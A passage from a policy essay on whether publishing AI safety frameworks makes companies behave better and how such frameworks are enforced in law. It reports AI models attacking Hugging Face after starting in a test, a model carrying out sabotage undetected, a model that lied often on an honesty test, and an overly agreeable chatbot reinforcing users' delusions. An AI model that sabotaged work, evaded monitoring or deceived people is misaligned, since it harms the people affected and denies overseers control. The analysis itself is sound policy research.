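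The company also chooses its reviewers and can decline to invite them back. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is willing to give offence. But it needs companies to give it access. Anthropic has compared its embedded assessors to bank examiners, who spend long periods inside the firms they inspect. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't end an inspection because it disliked the last report.

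Companies could reduce the problem without publishing dangerous details. They could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, examine the same evidence and publish any disagreement. They could also set an expiry date for commercial redactions. Information about how a company trained its July models may be very valuable to a competitor in August but much less so a year later, when readers could still use it to judge whether METR and Anthropic had been right.

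## Whether publication changes what firms do

Even if an outside reviewer confirms that a company's published account is accurate, the company may be doing exactly what it would have done without publishing. Most people who want AI companies to publish red lines and reasons hope that publication will also make the companies behave better. There are good arguments that it will, and some that it will make them behave worse.

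### How publication could improve conduct

Employees can cite a published promise, which the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed could not do. An engineer who thinks a launch would break the company's safety framework can therefore object more easily than they could, because a manager who wants to go ahead must explain the breach as well as argue about the risk. This only works if the engineer knows how the framework is being carried out. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than anyone else, including directors, senior managers and most other employees.

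Customers can leave, as some ChatGPT users did over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Companies that build AI models into their own products have more reason than ordinary users to read the documents, because they take on some of the risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose. The four that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also sell to consumers. Their customers may be asking for more disclosure, although one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39 out of 100. Investors have had less chance to react, since Anthropic sold no shares to the public until November 2026.

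When one company publishes a safety commitment or weakens one, its rivals can do the same. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that once one company has committed to a measure, the others find it harder to call that measure impractical. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

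Publishing a document can also force a company to make a decision. Before the company can say what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level, its staff have to work out an answer and agree on it. OpenAI, for example, had to settle its safeguards for the Critical level before it could announce that Astra was fit for release. This may be the most dependable benefit of publication, because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the document. But a company can easily lose this benefit by writing vaguely, since a vague sentence requires no decision.

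### How publication could make things worse

A company that expects critics to hold it to its commitments has a reason to word them so that they are hard to break. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) looked for such loosening in the twelve companies' safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions. In 75% of the cases where a company changed the substance of an existing commitment, it weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI that substantially sped up research, such as to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

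The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. Counting these as changes lowers the share of weakenings to slightly less than half. Some of the weakenings may also have been sensible, since a company should drop a test that no longer works.

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have learned of each change. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. For 64% of the changes, the account did not show what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it did not mention even the general kind of commitment. By the first, stricter standard, the accounts missed 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every change for most of its revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026. Its account of that revision missed 58 of the 86 changes by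 the stricter standard.

These figures are less exact than they look. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, though using other models' codes gave much the same overall results. The study also can't show that publication caused the loosening, because nobody outside the companies can see whether they loosen their unpublished rules just as often.

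Publication can also discourage candour, because a company that reports a danger gives its critics and opponents in court evidence that a silent rival does not. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 developers published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. They suggest that good test scores help sell a model, whereas reporting risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

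Disclosure can also take the place of action. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they gave even higher figures, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment was very different from a company publishing a system card, but a company might similarly feel that it has dealt with a risk by describing it, and readers might give it too much credit for its honesty.

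### Whether companies published what they promised

A promise to publish is the simplest kind to check. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, and 12 of the 20 have published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

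The dates suggest that the promise to publish frameworks had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The public deadline, with ministers and journalists about to gather in Paris, seems to have made the four companies publish by then, even if some would have done so eventually.

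Even so, the deadline did not get every company to publish. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that month that most of the sixteen had not met every part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues identified six signatories that still had no framework at the end of 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, to publish one. Neither company was penalized, and neither seems to have lost much by breaking its promise.

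Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, also rated the twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies have copied each other much less than they could. The companies scored lowest on analysing and evaluating risk, and none reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept.

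These percentages measure what companies promise, not what they do, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a short document. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also rates companies' other safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework, which came third. The raters disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

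A company's conduct can also diverge from its promises over time. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the level in the draft, and in August it published a final version of the framework without those thresholds. xAI was free to change a document it had called a draft, but anyone who had relied on the thresholds would have been disappointed.

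### Whether companies kept their promises

The most thorough attempt to score what companies did is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 16 companies and the eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point only where a company had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports.

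The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored lowest, with 13.3%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. The body of the paper gives the model-weights average as 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores only fit 17%.

The study measured public evidence of conduct, so a company could keep its promise and still score zero. This matters most for security, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-made images and sound, often because they made no models that produce either. Many of the questions were also hard to judge. The two scorers had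 to decide, for example, what counts as "empowering" a safety team, and they agreed on about three-quarters of their initial marks.

The scores still give some evidence of when companies keep promises, or at least when they show that they have. All sixteen published what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to do. None met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology, which would have earned them very little. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Signing two months earlier could hardly have made the promise much more effective. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business already fitted the commitments, so its higher scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

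The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, takes a broader approach. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades combine written policies, test results, incidents and public statements, so a company can improve its grade by writing a better policy or by behaving better. They also partly reflect the institute's own priorities, since companies can earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

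The institute has published four editions and kept most of its indicators the same, which should make trends visible. Meta rose from D to D+ after publishing a more detailed framework, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C. But the latest edition added indicators on military use and serious incidents, so a lower grade may partly reflect those additions. Meta may have published its framework to get a better grade, but the institute notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the experts complained that companies weakening their pause pledges were "moving the goalposts". The experts' evidence predates the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, so the index does not reflect that both companies did, for a few weeks, some of what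 they no longer promised to do.

Rankings like these may work mainly by giving critics information to use against companies. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index, which rates technology and telecoms companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read the organisers' internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaigning groups, and found that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy information. This finding concerns how campaigners could use the index and doesn't show how far companies changed.

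Public scores could not show whether companies comply even if researchers had unlimited time, because scorers outside a company see little beyond the documents that describe how it means to govern itself. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these documents from three deeper kinds of evidence: internal reports, interviews about what staff really do, and the technical systems themselves. A reviewer with access to this evidence could settle many of the questions that Wang's team had to mark as zero. Expecting a review might also improve behaviour, since research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews by 2025.

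### The rise and fall of the transparency index

Repeated measurements are better than single ones for testing whether publication has an effect. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run three times, awards developers up to 100 points for what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users.

| Round | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Who compiled the information |
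|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change shown in the last column. The researchers asked companies to fill in a report and promised to publish their scores, and the companies disclosed previously private facts on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. The index did lead companies to disclose more, and some also set up internal procedures for answering, but a company can describe its practices more fully without improving them.

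The average fell by 17 points in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described this as a decline in transparency. The comparison is shaky because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others had become stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point just by saying that its model generates text. The sample had also changed, and xAI and Midjourney, which were not in the 2024 round, scored only 14 each. Reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as much as those from companies, partly because outsiders can't find unpublished facts.

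Following the same companies over time removes some of these problems. Six companies took part in all three rounds, and all six scored higher in 2024 and then lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Both filled in their own reports each time, so the change in who compiled the reports can't explain their lower scores. Harder questions may explain some of the drop, but AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and not in 2025. Some companies probably did become more secretive, but by less than the 17-point drop suggests.

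Over the longer period from 2023 to 2025, the six companies gained about seven points on average. Large rises at AI21 Labs and Amazon accounted for the whole gain, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of the group to the bottom. If the index put pressure on every company to disclose more, commercial pressure to keep secrets outweighed it at Meta and OpenAI.

The index may also have prompted companies to disclose more about how they protect their model weights, one of the areas where companies did worst in Wang's study. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies in that study had published nothing on this that met its criteria. Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies now disclosed such measures, and they credit their index with prompting some of the disclosures. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, so the numbers don't give a rate of improvement. But the disclosures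 suggest that some of the earlier silence was habit, and that companies could end it without putting their security at risk.

### The audit of face-analysis products

The closest thing AI has to a before-and-after test of public criticism comes from *Gender Shades*, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. They tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies and sent them the results before publication.

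Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding two companies, and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

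The three named companies had improved a great deal in little more than a year, and all now did better than the two unnamed ones. Amazon, one of those two, had the money and engineers to fix its product, so the simplest explanation is that the audit made the named companies pay attention to the problem.

The comparison is not a proper experiment, because the first audit did not measure Amazon and Kairos, which might have improved as quickly from a worse start. IBM also said when that audit appeared that it had been working for months on a more accurate version. A company that knew which test was coming could have tuned its product to similar photographs. Even so, this is better evidence that publication changes what firms do than anything about safety frameworks, because the same outsiders tested the same products twice on the same pictures, without needing the companies' permission.

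The audit also had a narrow aim. It led companies to make face analysis more accurate, which helps people a product would have misclassified, but it did not address whether anyone should use the technology to watch crowds.

### Restaurant grades and pay gaps

Governments have required disclosure in other industries for long enough to test its effects. The most famous case is restaurant hygiene grades. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants cards graded A, B or C, based on official inspections, to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Economists and lawyers cited the study for years as proof that a simple public grade can make people safer.

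Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in 2019 with more complete data and found that the fall in illness could not be attributed to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Illness fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Inspection scores also rose, but that doesn't necessarily mean kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors may hesitate to deny a restaurant an A over a single point. In 2012 Ho had found that almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades gave diners little basis for comparison.

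British rules on pay reporting provide better evidence. Since 2018, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay every year, using a standard formula. Economists can compare firms just above that size with firms just below it, before and after the rule took effect. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, by Emma Duchini and colleagues, estimated that the rule closed 19% of the pay gap at the affected firms. A separate study by Jack Blundell estimated that the gap narrowed by 1.6 percentage points.

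In both studies the gap narrowed mainly because men's pay grew more slowly, and people disagree about whether that counts as a success. The law's supporters wanted women to earn more, but a firm can improve its published figure more cheaply by holding down men's pay than by raising women's. Firms did change their conduct, but not in the way many people had hoped. The evidence is also strongest for firms with roughly 250 employees, and large, famous employers may have responded differently.

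Researchers have no such natural comparison for AI safety frameworks because they lack a similar group of companies that published nothing. About a dozen companies published frameworks within 18 months of each other, under the same public pressure, while their technology and commercial position were changing rapidly.

### How the evidence ranks

The three grades of evidence separate these findings quite sharply. The table puts the strongest first.

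| Evidence | Grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| UK pay reporting | Effect on conduct | A different industry, and an unexpected way of closing the gap |
| Face-analysis audit | Effect on products, probably | No earlier test of the unnamed companies |
| Restaurant grades | Effect, disputed | The fall in illness did not survive reanalysis |
| Transparency index, 2024 round | Effect on disclosure only | Says nothing about safety |
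| Wang and colleagues | Compliance, in part | Companies may comply without saying so |
| Future of Life Institute | Existence and compliance combined | Depends on the experts' judgement |
| Stelling and colleagues, Zhu and the Seoul trackers | Existence | Cover documents, not conduct |

The timing of the Seoul frameworks is slightly stronger evidence than its place in the bottom row implies, because it suggests that a dated promise got several documents published. But no study like those economists have done on pay reporting shows that publishing a framework made an AI company test more carefully or release a model later. Publication may still have had an effect, since nobody has been able to run such a study. The individual cases where a company seems to have held back because of its own published rules, such as OpenAI's extra restrictions on Astra in August 2026, are some evidence that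 it did.

### What made disclosure work

The more successful disclosures used measures that the companies had not chosen, and readers could compare companies by a single number without knowing how the business worked. Outsiders did the measuring in the face audit, and British law sets the formula that employers use to calculate their own pay gaps. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and pass marks, so two companies can both report that they tested for biological risks without giving readers any way to tell which model is more dangerous.

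The measurement also has to stay the same long enough to show a change. Raji and Buolamwini could use the same photographs a year later, and the pay formula has hardly changed since 2018. AI tests stop being useful much sooner, because models reach the maximum score or have been trained on the answers. OpenAI retired two biology tests, for example, so readers can't use them to compare Astra with its successors.

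*Full Disclosure* (2007), a comparison of many disclosure laws by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, stresses that people must receive information when they can use it. A diner who sees a restaurant's grade at the door can still go elsewhere. Almost nobody chooses a chatbot by reading a system card of more than a hundred pages, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers. A hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. Employees, journalists, business customers and legislators are more promising readers, but they need someone to turn the document into findings they can use. METR and critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz already do some of this.

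Companies respond most readily to publicity when the remedy costs little. Microsoft could make its face analysis more accurate by collecting more varied pictures and retraining, which also gave it a better product to sell. Better resistance to misuse might likewise make an AI company's product easier to sell, at least to business customers. Delaying a model for three months usually wouldn't, so publicity will probably do more to improve safeguards than to bring about pauses.

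Some important features of AI models could meet these conditions now. Anyone can buy access to the leading public models, so independent researchers could test each of them every few months with the same set of attempts to get forbidden help. They could publish the failure rates by company and keep some of the attempts secret so that no company could train its models for them.

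## When a published promise can be enforced by law

A court can make a company pay even when embarrassment wouldn't change its behavior, but several things have to happen first. A safety framework begins as a statement on a website that no customer has signed, so someone who relied on it usually has no legal claim if the company ignores it. The statement becomes enforceable when a statute or an agreement with a government makes it a legal duty. Someone with the right to sue must then learn of a breach and think the case worth bringing. A judge has to decide what the company's words required, and the penalty has to be large enough for managers to care.

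### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most direct attempt to hold AI companies to their own frameworks. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't specify which abilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary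 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, but a public body could learn from them about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 before the public does.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This defence covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework through an honest misreading.

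A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The state's attorney general alone can sue for the penalty, so a customer, a rival or a campaign group can only complain to that office.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. An employee can sue over retaliation and recover legal costs. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protections don't cover talking to the press, and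 employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A company can also change its promise. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, even if that pledge had been in the document California enforces.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, giving the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law omits this requirement. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend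 the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules, but also want California to strengthen outside assessment.

### Europe and New York

The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole). The Code of Practice, published a month earlier, describes how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta must do so another way. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, so a breach of the Code matters mainly as evidence that the company has broken the Act.

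The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

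New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act close to California's law, with the same main definitions and a similar duty to publish and follow a framework. The biggest difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules and charge large developers for its running costs. Its rules could settle what a vague duty means without new legislation or a lawsuit. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

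| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | European Commission | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
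| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Regulator can withdraw a model | No | Yes | No |

Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal action could block or override any of these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order from President Trump that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

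### What companies wrote for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The Preparedness Framework's top level of cyber ability, Critical, is nearly the same as the legal document's top level, Tier 3. But the legal document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at this level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. There, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". California can therefore most easily enforce the weaker promise.

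The legal document is stronger in other respects. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation and commits OpenAI to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish a log of material changes. But OpenAI warns that its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself.

Anthropic had separated its documents in a similar way shortly before SB 53 took effect. Drawing on the Midas Project's monitoring, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She concludes that the only legally enforceable promises are vague ones.

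OpenAI left the halt, the most costly promise it had made, out of the document written for regulators, which fits Gallagher's account better than a more sympathetic one. On the sympathetic account, keeping a separate voluntary document may preserve promises that would otherwise disappear. A company needs to know which sentences it could be sued over, and if it could be sued over every one, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones. A separate document also lets researchers revise their methods without consulting a lawyer about each change.

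SB 53 bans misleading statements in anything a company publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI knowingly made a false claim that it had followed its Preparedness Framework, the attorney general might be able to sue over the claim, even though the framework is voluntary.

An earlier incident at xAI shows why a lawyer might recommend vague wording. In August 2025 xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, Gallagher writes, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If SB 53 had been in force then, the attorney general could have based much of a legal case on the published limit and the score.

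### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had launched without them. The group said OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks.

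OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company called its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its Safety Advisory Group had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

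OpenAI's reading may be what the framework's writers intended, but its defence is still uncomfortable because the company interpreted its own rule in its favour when a launch depended on that interpretation. A judge might read the ambiguity against OpenAI because it wrote the sentence, as judges often do with contracts, or might hesitate to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. No judge has had to decide, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

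The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face over several days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He thought a plain reading of the framework would rate them Critical, but conceded that its wording left room for dispute. The framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws used in the attack qualified.

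In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, this time based on the legal document. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although the framework sets out tiers for cyber, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that the legal document explains how its existing practices meet the rules.

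OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and never plainly promised to publish them, which weakens the complaint about tiers. The missing assessment of loss of control is a better argument, because SB 53 itself requires a summary of each assessment made under the framework and of its results. OpenAI could reply that the alignment tests in Astra's system card are that summary, but they don't show which tier the model reached. The tier matters because Tier 2 includes the ability to reliably evade monitoring, and Astra had sometimes carried out sabotage undetected when staff told it to.

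If a court counted three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so the penalty alone would hardly influence a launch. A finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might have more influence, because customers and other states could use it.

### Investigations after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face also exposed a gap in SB 53. A critical safety incident generally has to involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and injured nobody. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the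 law, called the omission a mistake. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. A company under investigation has an obvious reason to look cooperative. It may also prefer stricter rules that bind its rivals too over restrictions that it alone has adopted.

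Officials used older powers in the meantime. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, and a group of 15 states wrote to demand an explanation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also noted reports of a federal investigation. By early December, none of this had led to a publicly known suit under SB 53. A subpoena can still give officials the internal records that the Midas Project lacked when it made its argument.

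### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection laws. These laws don't require a company to have published a safety framework. A state usually has to show that the company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead ordinary customers about something that mattered to them.

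According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI responded that it had built parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

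These are allegations, and OpenAI can argue that a general assurance of safety is too vague to mislead anyone. But the company admitted in its published account of the GPT-4o update that it had gone ahead despite testers' doubts about the model's behaviour, which could hurt its case. A jury might see the admission as a sign of good faith or as proof that the company had been warned.

The possible consequences are much larger than under SB 53. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, noted that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge may doubt that a consumer case is the right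 place for that demand, since few of the alleged harms to ChatGPT's users came from a model improving itself.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had already used their authority over charities to obtain safety promises from OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Attorneys general supervise charities to make sure that their assets serve the public purpose. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the two states not to object. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, describes the memorandum as binding.

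Under these terms, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require safeguards, including stopping a release, even if the model is within the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair is a member of the foundation's board but only an observer on the corporation's. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

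This arrangement is more durable than a framework because managers can't remove it by publishing a new version with a justification. The committee can also act on dangers that no threshold covers. But it has no duty to use its power to stop a release. An attorney general could object if OpenAI abolished the committee or withheld a model from its review, but would find it much harder to challenge the committee for approving a risky release after looking at the evidence. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so most of the people who can stop a launch also help run the business.

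### Safety statements by a listed company

After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors also had reason to read its safety documents closely. American securities law forbids a listed company to mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, but it doesn't require the company to be safe or to keep its promises.

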